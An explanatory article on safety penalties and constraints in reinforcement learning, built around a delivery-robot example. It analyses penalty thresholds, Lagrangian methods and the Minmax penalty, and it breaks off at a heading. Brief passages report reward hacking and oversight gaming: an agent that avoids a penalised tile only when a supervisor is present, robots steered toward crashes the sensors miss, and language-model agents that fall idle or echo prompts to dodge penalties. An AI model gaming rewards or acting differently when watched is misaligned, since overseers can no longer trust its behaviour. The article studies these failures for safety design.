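# Human-specified safety penalties in reinforcement learning: what happens when they are wrong or incomplete

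## How designers tell a learning agent what counts as failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Nothing in this procedure refers to safety, so a designer who wants the agent to avoid collisions or injuries has to express this in a form the training algorithm can use, usually by listing the states that count as failures and assigning numbers to them. Training uses no other information about safety.

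For example, a robot that carries parcels from a depot to customers might have two routes. The short route earns 10 per delivery but has a 1% chance of a crash, which earns nothing. The long route earns 8 and has no risk. The robot's *state* is its situation at one moment, including its location, its charge and any obstacles. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as turning left or stopping. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much it earns after each step, and the *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Mathematicians call a task with these parts a Markov decision process.

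Because outcomes depend partly on chance, training aims to maximize the *expected return*, the total reward that a policy earns on average. Always taking the short route has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, compared with 8 for the long route. A robot trained on these rewards therefore takes the short route and crashes about once in 100 trips. Training has found the best policy for the rewards the designer chose, which treat a crash as no worse than one lost delivery.

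Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and in these a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected return of a policy π as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. This is the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t, summed over all steps and averaged over chance. Discounting shrinks penalties too. With γ = 0.95, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the decision that caused it counts for about 36% of its nominal size. The delivery robot makes only one choice per trip, so we can leave discounting out of that example.

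### Three ways to specify safety

The simplest method is to put a penalty inside the reward. The designer lists the failure states, here "crashed", and subtracts an amount P whenever the robot enters one. The short route is now worth 9.9 − 0.01P, so the long route is worth more once P is large enough. Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, a designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable, but has no way to turn that level into the correct penalty and check it before training. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to limit crashes during training, even if it eventually produces a safe robot.

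Their preferred alternative is a separate cost function with a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the pay is high, reckless driving can be the profitable policy. The designer can instead fix the acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine, technically called a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate. Such a task is formally called a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Kushwaha and colleagues trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. The agent must maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c is the expected total cost and d is the cost limit.

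Designers still have to define the cost. *ActSafe* (2024) gives a typical example from robot navigation, in which the reward is the negative distance to the destination and the cost is 1 for every collision. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a wider range of costs. Some are all-or-nothing and apply when the agent exceeds a speed limit, touches the ground with a restricted limb or leaves the permitted region. Others are graded, such as one that grows as the agent rises above a set height.

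Designers need to specify the limit as carefully as the cost, because the same number can mean different things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to state a safety constraint. Some bound the average cost, while others bound the cost with probability 1, that is, on practically every run. Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 per crash, has a limit of 0.01 per trip, and crashes on one in 100 trips by the short route. It may take the short route every time if the limit applies to the average cost, which is exactly 0.01, but it may never take that route if the limit must hold with probability 1, because a single crash exceeds the limit.

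A third method makes safety an objective separate from the task, then combines the two by summing or ranking them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses a sum, mixing a task reward with a safety reward that depends only on the state and acts as a bonus for compliance or a penalty for being somewhere unsafe. Ranking the objectives is called a lexicographic approach. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, develop algorithms that maximise the first reward signal and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the second.

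When safety is ranked above task reward, even a tiny difference in safety outweighs any amount of reward. The delivery robot would take the long route even if the short one gave a reward of 10,000 and led to a crash only once in a million trips. Task reward affects the choice only when the options are equally safe. In an example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), an agent in one starting state gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. In another starting state, where both sides are equally safe, it goes right and collects the reward.

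| Method | What counts as failure | Numbers the designer sets | What the detector must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside the reward | A list of failure states | The penalty for each | Every entry into a listed state |
| Cost function with a limit | A list of states, or a measured quantity such as speed | The cost of each violation and the cost limit | The cost at every step |
| Separate safety objective | Whatever the safety signal measures | Its values, plus weights or a ranking | The safety signal at every step |

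The methods overlap more than the table suggests. Wachi and colleagues point out that a designer can turn a list of unsafe states into a cost function by assigning 1 to each listed state and 0 to all others. Ray and colleagues consider constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning closely related. They chose constraints because a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, past which extra safety brings no benefit.

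Formal papers tend to define a function that detects failure. *SafeAdapt* (2026) assumes a labelling function that marks actions in each state as safe or unsafe, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a constraint function that signals to the agent whether it has violated a constraint. On a real robot, that function is a bumper switch, a camera with image-recognition software, or a person watching. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) separates explicit constraints, which a formula can check, from implicit ones, which are too complex for a formula and need a learned function. A speed limit is an explicit constraint, while "do not frighten pedestrians" would be an implicit one, and a learned function will sometimes misclassify whether a pedestrian is frightened.

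### Four kinds of error

A specification can work without being exact. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the training reward as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and calls it misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order than the developers would. By that test, crash penalties of 500 and 5,000 are equally good for the delivery robot, since both rank the long route above the short one. The errors that matter are those that rank the wrong behaviour highest, and they fall into four kinds.

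A penalty can be too small or too large. A penalty of 50 lowers the value of the short route from 9.9 to 9.4, which is still more than the alternative's 8, so the robot crashes as often as it would with no penalty. If every street carried some small risk, a huge penalty would make staying in the depot the best policy, and Ray and colleagues warn that an agent under too severe a penalty may fail to learn anything. The weights in a multi-objective sum can also be too small or too large. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this misweighting, meaning that the proxy and the true reward cover the same concerns but differ on their relative importance.

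A designer can penalize the wrong set of states. If the list covers only collisions with people, vehicles and walls, a delivery robot whose long route crosses wet concrete gets no penalty for ruining it, so training gives the robot no reason to steer around it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) has a similar example, in which a robot breaks a vase while moving a box, and describes an explicit list of all such constraints as both laborious to write and brittle. The list can also include too much. If it counts any contact with a person as a crash, the robot is penalized each time a customer touches it while taking a parcel.

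*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes two further categories that apply here. In the first, the proxy covers too narrow a domain, as when a city monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In the second, the proxy captures the right concept through the wrong quantity. A designer who penalises high speed as a substitute for penalising crashes wrongly counts a fast run down an empty path as a failure and leaves out slow collisions.

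A designer can set a limit on failures that is too loose or too tight for the task. One crash per 100 trips may look strict, but a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day can comply with it and crash ten times a day. The standard constrained problem, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe it, assumes that at least one policy satisfies every limit. If all streets carry some risk, the only policy that satisfies a limit of zero is not driving. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cautions that a limit of zero or below may ruin task performance. A limit of zero is not necessarily a mistake, though. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a method for hard constraints, deliberately sets the limit of every competing method to zero in its experiments, to aim at safety with near certainty.

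**Faulty detection.** A designer can list the right failures and set the right penalties and limits, but the sensor may still report failures incorrectly. If a bumper sensor misses half of all crashes at random, a penalty of P has the effect of P/2, and a robot that just meets a limit of one reported crash per 100 trips averages two real ones. Raising the penalty or tightening the limit can compensate. Neither helps if the sensor misses only slow impacts, because those incur no penalty at any value of P, and training can steer the robot towards hitting things slowly. False alarms also do harm, since a sensor that registers every speed bump as a crash makes a safe street look dangerous.

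Detection may also depend on whether anyone is watching. One task in Leike and colleagues punishes the agent for stepping on a certain tile only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe whether one is. They compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

When safety is a constraint rather than part of the reward, the designer no longer has to guess a penalty, but the limit, the list and the detector can all still be wrong. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constrained training is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn reward functions, and they conjecture that keeping the "don'ts" apart from the "dos" makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against striking people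 applies whatever the robot is assembling. This is a reasonable case for a separate cost function, but an agent trained on a wrong one may still be unsafe. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flaw in its task reward.

### When the specification is right and training falls short

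A robot can crash even though its designer specified everything correctly. Suppose the penalty is 1,000, which makes the short route worth −0.1 and the long route better. If the robot tries the short route 50 times during training, the chance that it never crashes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In that case its data include no penalty, so the robot estimates the short route's value at 10 and the long route's at 8. More practice would correct this failure of learning, but it would only make the robot whose penalty is 50 settle more firmly on the short route.

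Leike and colleagues built this distinction into their test suite, a set of tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each task has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want, including safety. They call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical, in which case a bad score means that the agent failed to learn or to cope with changed conditions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps the same division when it tests language models on these tasks. The division is harder to apply outside a test suite, where the performance function is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for, so nobody can consult it.

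Designers can check whether a problem lies in the training or the specification by first measuring the trained agent against its specification. If the limit is one crash per 100 trips and the robot crashes five times, training fell short. If the robot meets the limit and people still object to how it drives, the specification is wrong, and a better algorithm will only pursue the wrong objective more competently. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write that an agent with a misaligned objective cannot be safe "no matter how good the agent algorithm is". Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to satisfy the constraint once training has converged from those that also guarantee it during training. With the first type, a crash halfway through training reveals little about the specification.

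Evidence about these errors comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own weaknesses. Proofs can establish exactly when a penalty or a limit selects the safe policy, but only for tasks that satisfy their assumptions. In simulations and gridworlds, researchers can write down both the true objective and the faulty one and measure the difference, but the tasks are small and include only hazards the researchers thought of. Researchers make the same comparison in experiments with language models and software agents, which are closer to the systems in daily use. Researchers have to watch people write reward functions to learn which mistakes designers tend to make. Records of deployed systems document real harm, but they seldom isolate its cause and they omit whatever nobody reported. Tests of methods that learn the specification from people, or that act without anyone to ask, can show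 how well an agent manages without a complete hand-written list, but only for the hazards the testers included.

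## Proofs about how large the penalty must be

A penalty determines how much task reward justifies risking a crash, rather than forbidding crashes outright. The delivery robot's short route earns an average of 9.9 − 0.01P, where P is the penalty, and its long route earns 8, so it takes the short route whenever P is below 190. If only one in 1,000 trips ends in a crash, instead of one in 100, the short route earns 9.99 − 0.001P and the break-even penalty rises to 1,990. Rarer crashes need larger penalties because the robot receives the penalty on fewer trips.

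More generally, suppose the risky route gives a reward of R when it succeeds and fails with probability p, while the safe route gives L. The break-even penalty is (R − L)/p − R, which does not depend on how bad a crash is. A designer who values the damage from a crash at 150 can set the penalty P to 150 and accept any crashes that follow, since they are worth it by that valuation. But a designer who wants no avoidable crashes needs to know p, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

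If both routes carry some risk, the denominator becomes the difference between the two risks. Suppose the long route crashes on 0.9% of trips instead of none. The break-even penalty is then about 1,970, roughly ten times the original, because switching routes now prevents only one crash in 1,000 trips.

The penalty is easier to interpret when each action has only one possible outcome. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) multiply the usual penalty for a step by a constant whenever the agent enters a bad region. The constant is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid the region. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a constant of 50, the penalty for entering is 5, so the agent will enter the region rather than take a 60-step detour. To penalize worse harms more, they multiply by the constant again at each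 level, which makes the next two penalties 250 and 12,500.

A penalty also cannot set a chosen level of risk. Suppose the operator tolerates one crash per 200 trips. The best policy within that limit takes the short route on a random half of trips, but no penalty reliably produces it. With a penalty below 190 the robot always takes the short route, and above 190 it never does. At exactly 190 both routes are worth 8, so every mixture scores the same. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give a two-action example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

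### Failures that become certain before they happen

A car can be travelling too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian, so that no action will prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable. The agent receives the penalty only at the collision, and discounting reduces the penalty's weight in earlier decisions. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the agent at the last moment when it could still brake in time.

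They assume that failure follows within H* steps once it has become unavoidable. After a failure the agent stays in the failure state and receives −C at every step forever. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max. The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one:

- The unsafe action can earn at most r_max on each of H* steps and then −C on every later step. Its discounted total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1 − γ).
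- The safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, earning at least r_min per step. Its total is at least r_min/(1 − γ).

Requiring the first total to be smaller than the second, and solving for C, gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound grows slowly at first and then very fast. Because the penalty C applies at every step, the equivalent one-off penalty is C/(1 − γ), or 100C.

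| H* | C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

Massiani and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They prove that if the time to an unavoidable failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe and as rewarding as safety permits. Their threshold also grows exponentially with the time to failure. For the rewards and discount factor in the table, their formula gives one-off penalties of about 13 and 15,300 for delays of 10 and 500 steps, close to the values above. They also prove that any penalty above the threshold works equally well, so in theory a designer who is unsure of the threshold can choose a much larger penalty.

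These guarantees depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the engineer has listed every unsafe state. Thomas and colleagues do not require a list of irrecoverable states, since that would take detailed knowledge of how the system moves between states. But whatever the value of C, a harmful state missing from the list of unsafe states gets ordinary reward in the proof, and the "safe" action may lead straight to it.

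Another assumption is that each action has only one possible outcome. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. An action is then acceptable if the agent can take it and still keep its probability of ever failing below p. Any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for the required penalty now has qγ^H − p in a denominator. With the same rewards and discount factor, H = 10 and q = 0.9, C must exceed about 0.24 when p is 0.05 and about 13 when p is 0.8. If p is larger than qγ^H, no penalty meets the condition. The appendix remarks that q cannot exceed p, but if that were true, no penalty would ever meet the condition. The extension is therefore useful only for tasks in which every unacceptable action leads to failure with a probability well above p.

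The proof also compares the true values of actions, which an agent has to estimate. Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to an agent that predicts a set of possible next states and plans for the worst of them, provided the set always contains the actual next state. The guarantee does not cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over its predictions instead because planning for the worst appeared to make exploration too cautious.

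Many training methods also give the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that a strong enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty, so it recommends scaling the penalty with the bonus.

Whether a finite threshold exists also depends on the form of the penalty. Some methods penalise the amount by which a policy exceeds a cost limit, and often square that amount. Suppose each unit of excess earns g in extra reward and an excess of x incurs a penalty of ρx². The excess that maximises reward minus penalty is g/(2ρ), which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a squared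 penalty and prove that the final policy exceeds its limit by at most a chosen small amount, not that it meets the limit exactly.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that works for any task rewards, in tasks where outcomes depend on chance. Each task ends when the agent reaches one of several final states, some of them unsafe, and rewards are not discounted. The paper calls a policy safe if, from every starting point, no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state. This standard is relative, so a safe policy may still often end in an unsafe state if the environment is dangerous.

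Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps to a final state, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. *Controllability*, written K here, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of different policies, there is a largest difference, over all states, between their chances of ending safely from the same state. K is the smallest of these largest differences. It is 1 when outcomes are certain and approaches 0 as outcomes come to depend only on chance. Taken literally, the definition gives K = 0 whenever two policies are equally safe from every state, such as two safe routes round a block, so such pairs must be excluded.

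If task rewards lie between R_MIN and R_MAX, the Minmax penalty is

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/K}.

The agent receives this negative number in place of its usual reward when it enters an unsafe final state. The reasoning resembles the break-even calculation. An unsafe policy might earn R_MAX on each of D steps while the safest policy earns R_MIN, so the most the agent can gain by being unsafe is (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D. In at least one state, the unsafe policy also raises the probability of failure by at least K. A penalty larger than this maximum gain divided by K therefore always outweighs the gain.

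This argument holds only if the range of rewards includes zero. If every step has a reward of exactly −1, the formula gives a penalty of 1, and an agent two steps from its goal would prefer to fail after one step with a total reward of −1.1.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s0 and should reach s3 through s2 while avoiding s1, which is unsafe and one step from s0. Each step gives a reward of −1. Action a1 leads from s0 to s2 with probability 1 − p and to s1 with probability p, and a2 has these probabilities reversed. From s2, either action reaches s3 with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent in s2.

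When p = 0, a1 always reaches the goal in two steps and a2 always fails in one. If failing gives a reward of −1, like any other step, the best policy is to fail at once. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty for failing is above 2. The formula gives the same threshold, because D = 2, K = 1 and (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2. As p approaches 0.5, the two actions become equally risky, K approaches 0 and the Minmax penalty grows without limit.

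Calculating D and K directly would require examining every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the penalty during training. It uses the agent's *value function*, a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from each state:

1. Start the lowest and highest rewards, and the lowest and highest values, at 0.
2. After each step, update all four with the reward just received and the estimated value of the current state.
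3. Set the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest value, or to the lowest reward if that is more negative.
4. If the agent has just entered an unsafe state, replace its reward with this penalty and continue training.

The algorithm uses the difference in values in place of (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D and leaves out K. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that this is exact when outcomes are certain, and that otherwise accidents lower the value estimates, which gradually raises the penalty. This can fail, as the delivery robot shows. Its values run from 0 to about 10, so the algorithm sets a penalty of about 10. The short route is then worth 9.8, and the robot keeps taking it. The penalty would grow only if some estimate fell below zero, and there is no reason for that to happen once the robot has learned a safe route worth 8. The full formula, with D = 1 and K = 0.01, gives a penalty of 1,000,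 which is more than enough.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, a later paper by mostly the same group, still uses the gap between the lowest and highest estimated values as the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) emphasise that this adds no new settings to tune.

Their earlier experiments began with a small grid containing a goal, a wall and one lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one with probability 0.25. They trained it for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced agents that ended up in the lava, while large ones lengthened training. The learned penalty struck a good balance between avoiding lava and keeping training short. When they varied the chance of a random action between 0 and 0.5, the learned penalty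 grew with it. The failure rate also grew, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava.

They then used a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards and any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Over 10 runs, they compared their method, TRPO with the learned penalty, with plain TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and two constrained algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, with cost limits set to 0. The other three methods quickly learned to collect reward along risky paths and kept colliding. Their method collided far less often and still learned to reach the goal, but it earned lower returns. In another task, with one large hazard between the robot and its goal, random disturbances made little difference to the failure rate over five runs.

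These results show that the learned penalty improves on a penalty of 1, but not that it improves on a larger penalty chosen by hand, because plain TRPO received only the fixed −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also acknowledge that their method applies only to failures that end the task and treats them all as equally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

### Does every weaker penalty fail?

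Theorem 1 of *ROSARL* has two parts. According to part (i), any penalty stronger than the Minmax value makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards. According to part (ii), any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. If both were true, the Minmax value would be the exact threshold, and a designer would know that any weaker penalty was a mistake.

Part (ii) is false. Suppose the delivery company changes its rates so that the long, safe route pays 10 and the short, risky one pays 8. The safer route now also pays more, so the robot takes it without a penalty. The formula still gives a minimum penalty of 1,000, because it depends only on the range of rewards and not on which route earns which reward. Even at the original rates, a penalty of 200 is enough to make the robot take the safe route.

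A more charitable reading is that every weaker penalty fails for at least some rewards. The least favourable rewards between 0 and 10 give 10 for the risky route and 0 for the safe one. The risky route is then worth 9.9 − 0.01P, so any penalty above 990 makes the robot choose the safe route. Even in this case, the formula gives a close upper bound rather than the exact threshold.

The four-state chain contradicts part (ii) as well. Comparing the values of the two actions gives the true threshold for each p:

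| p | K | Minmax penalty | Penalty above which the safest policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

The formula is exact when outcomes are certain, but at p = 0.4 it gives a penalty nearly four times as large as necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also plot a smaller penalty that leaves out the diameter, which lowers the value at p = 0.4 from 10 to 5, and show that it still yields safe policies when p is near 0.5. They call this result perhaps unexpected and take it as a sign that controllability matters more than diameter. The result is also a counterexample to part (ii).

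In a later poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) no longer claim an exact formula. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that guarantees safety regardless of task rewards, and prove only that it lies between two bounds. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for large problems. Part (i) is still useful because a penalty above the bound protects against the listed failures. But a smaller penalty may also be enough, and a designer who treats the bound as a minimum may set the penalty several times higher than the task needs.

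### What a very large penalty costs

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Their theorem permits any penalty above the threshold, so choosing an enormous one would seem to avoid these calculations, but they warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in practice.

Large penalties make learning harder partly because they add noise to the agent's estimates. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between two streets that each carry a 1% chance of a crash, but one gives slightly more reward. A crash changes a trip's total reward by 10 + P, and this variation makes the small difference between the streets harder to detect. With a penalty of 200, the robot needs about 440 trips down a street to estimate its average value to within a standard error of 1. With a penalty of 10,000, it needs about 990,000. *CSPO*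 describes the same effect in deep reinforcement learning, where large penalty coefficients add noise to the training updates and can make the agent too conservative. Thomas and colleagues found that simulated robots committed fewer violations under a larger C but took longer to learn their task. Some algorithms cancel much of the increase in the penalty, and *TAP* (2026) finds that under GRPO a larger penalty barely changes the update.

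The penalty at which the robot stops leaving the depot depends on how safe its best route is. Suppose staying there earns 0 and the long route now crashes on 0.1% of trips. The robot does best by taking the short route for penalties below 212, the long route for penalties between 212 and 7,992, and staying in the depot for penalties above 7,992. The designer has to choose a penalty in the middle range. If the long route instead crashes on 0.9% of trips, no penalty makes the robot take it. The robot takes the short route for every penalty below 990 and stays in the depot for every penalty above 990.

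*ROSARL* rules out this outcome by assuming that a policy that never finishes is infinitely bad. Real training setups often lack such a rule. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for forbidden actions. When they used a penalty without a reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the "inaction trap". They recommend keeping the task reward as the main incentive and penalising specific bad actions instead of a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.

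An agent can avoid penalties without stopping altogether. *RLNVR* (2025) reports on a language model trained with several penalties at once, including ones for repetition and empty responses. Each penalty may have looked reasonable by itself, but together they outweighed the positive rewards. The model fell back on echoing its prompt and other familiar text, even though one of the penalties was for echoing. The developers cut the penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance.

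No penalty can prevent failures that are unavoidable under every policy. The bound of Thomas and colleagues applies only while a safe action exists, and the car that can no longer stop will hit the pedestrian whatever the value of C. In the four-state chain with p = 0.25, even the safest policy ends in the unsafe state a quarter of the time, and raising the penalty from 4 to 4 million changes neither the policy nor the failure rate.

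## Proofs about constraints and separate objectives

A designer can state the delivery robot's target of one crash per 200 trips directly as a cost limit, whereas no fixed penalty reliably holds the robot to it. A constrained Markov decision process can have several cost functions, c₁ to cₘ, each with its own limit dᵢ on the expected total cost E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]. A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit, and the agent must find the feasible policy with the highest return.

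The robot's only cost is 1 per crash, and its expected cost is limited to 0.005 per trip. If x is the share of trips on the short route, the expected return is 8 + 1.9x and the expected cost is 0.01x. The limit means x can be at most 0.5. Since the return grows with x, the best policy takes the short route on half of trips and has an expected return of 8.95.

When the task is small and its probabilities are known, a computer can find such policies exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the problem is then a linear program, because return and cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. In larger tasks the agent has to learn by trial and error, and the usual method adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.

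### How training raises and lowers the multiplier

The multiplier λ is a weight on cost. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost, so at any one moment λ works exactly like a penalty. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Subtract the limit from the measured cost, multiply the difference by a step size, and add the result to λ. If λ falls below zero, reset it to zero.

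Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 1,200, and relearns its best policy in every round. At first it takes the short route, and λ rises by 6 each round because the cost exceeds the limit by 0.005. After 32 rounds λ reaches 192, just above the break-even penalty of 190. The robot switches to the long route and stops crashing, so λ falls to 186 and the robot switches back. λ then alternates between 186 and 192, so it stays near the break-even penalty without the designer having to estimate the crash probability. A smaller step size brings it closer to 190.

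The policy does not settle in the same way. Over many rounds, the robot takes the short route half the time on average, but if training stops when λ is 186, the finished robot always takes the short route and crashes twice as often as the limit allows. Fixing λ at 190 does not help either, because every mixture of the two routes then scores the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

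Szepesvári proposes changing the policy gradually and the multiplier faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, where the limit required an even split between the actions, the policy converged to that split, though slowly and with oscillations. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that a faster multiplier works in general.

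Delay also causes problems in deep reinforcement learning. *CSPO* describes agents that behave unsafely while the multiplier is small and become too cautious once it has grown large. Its algorithm adds an immediate correction to the policy update only while the estimated cost is over the limit. The analysis assumes that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. If every available action carried some risk and the limit were zero, the measured cost would always exceed the limit and the multiplier would rise forever.

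Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the final multiplier as a price. With a multiplier of 190, loosening the limit by 0.001 crashes per trip would earn the robot another 0.19 per trip. Designers can use the multiplier to check their limit. If a crash costs the company 5,000, a multiplier of 190 means the limit is far too loose.

The method finds the size of the penalty, but the designer still supplies the list of failures, the limit and the detector. If the bumper sensor misses half of all crashes, the short route's reported crash rate is 0.005, which meets the limit. The multiplier then stays at zero and the robot takes the short route on every trip.

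Some designers will also object to a robot choosing its route at random. Szepesvári notes that an optimal policy needs to randomise in no more states than there are limits, but says that even this is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want decisions they can explain and reproduce. Without randomisation, the delivery robot's best feasible policy is to take the long route every time, which earns 8 instead of 8.95. In larger tasks, checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

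### What a limit on expected cost permits

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average cost. Suppose the cost is 1 for each person a robot hits, and two policies both meet a limit of 0.005 on expected cost per trip.

| Measure | Hits one person on 1 trip in 200 | Hits 100 people on 1 trip in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per trip | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of hitting anyone | 0.5% | 0.005% |
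| Average cost over the worst 0.1% of trips | 1 | 5 |

The two policies count as equally safe under the expected-cost limit, although one concentrates all its harm in a rare catastrophe. The limit also allows the risk to fall on only some people. If the company serves two neighbourhoods equally often, the robot can meet the limit by always taking the short route in one and the long route in the other. This earns the same 8.95 as choosing each route by coin toss, but all the crashes happen in one neighbourhood.

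Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a crash, so a limit of 0.005 permits a 3.7% chance of crashing at that step.

One alternative is to limit the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues show that this fits the same framework if the agent receives a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can fail only once per episode, the expected cost is then the probability of failure, apart from discounting. The two kinds of limit are therefore identical for the delivery robot, whose trip ends when it crashes. They differ when failures vary in severity. In the table, the policy that hits 100 people has one hundredth of the other policy's probability of failure.

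A limit on *conditional value-at-risk* restricts the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. It can detect the catastrophe in the table only if the designer chooses a small enough fraction. A fraction of 1% is too large, because both policies have an average cost of 0.5 over the worst 1% of trips. Kushwaha and colleagues add that such limits usually break the linear structure of the standard problem, so they need specialised algorithms.

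Limits at every step are the strictest and would rule out both policies in the table. They suit cases where even one violation is unacceptable, such as a robot arm that is permanently damaged the first time its motors exceed a certain force. An expected-cost limit of zero has the same effect, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations practically never happen.

Engineers often enforce these limits with a filter between the policy and the machine. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define a system as safe if it never enters a given unsafe set from its permitted starting states. A *barrier function* marks the edge of a safe region, and the filter replaces any action that would take the system across that edge. For a car, the function has to depend on speed as well as distance, so that the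 filter brakes while stopping is still possible. According to the review, a related method called shielding needs prior information about the system to judge which actions are unsafe. Barrier filters may also find no permissible action or bring the system to a deadlock, which the review lists as an open problem. All these methods require someone to define the unsafe set.

### Weights, thresholds and rankings

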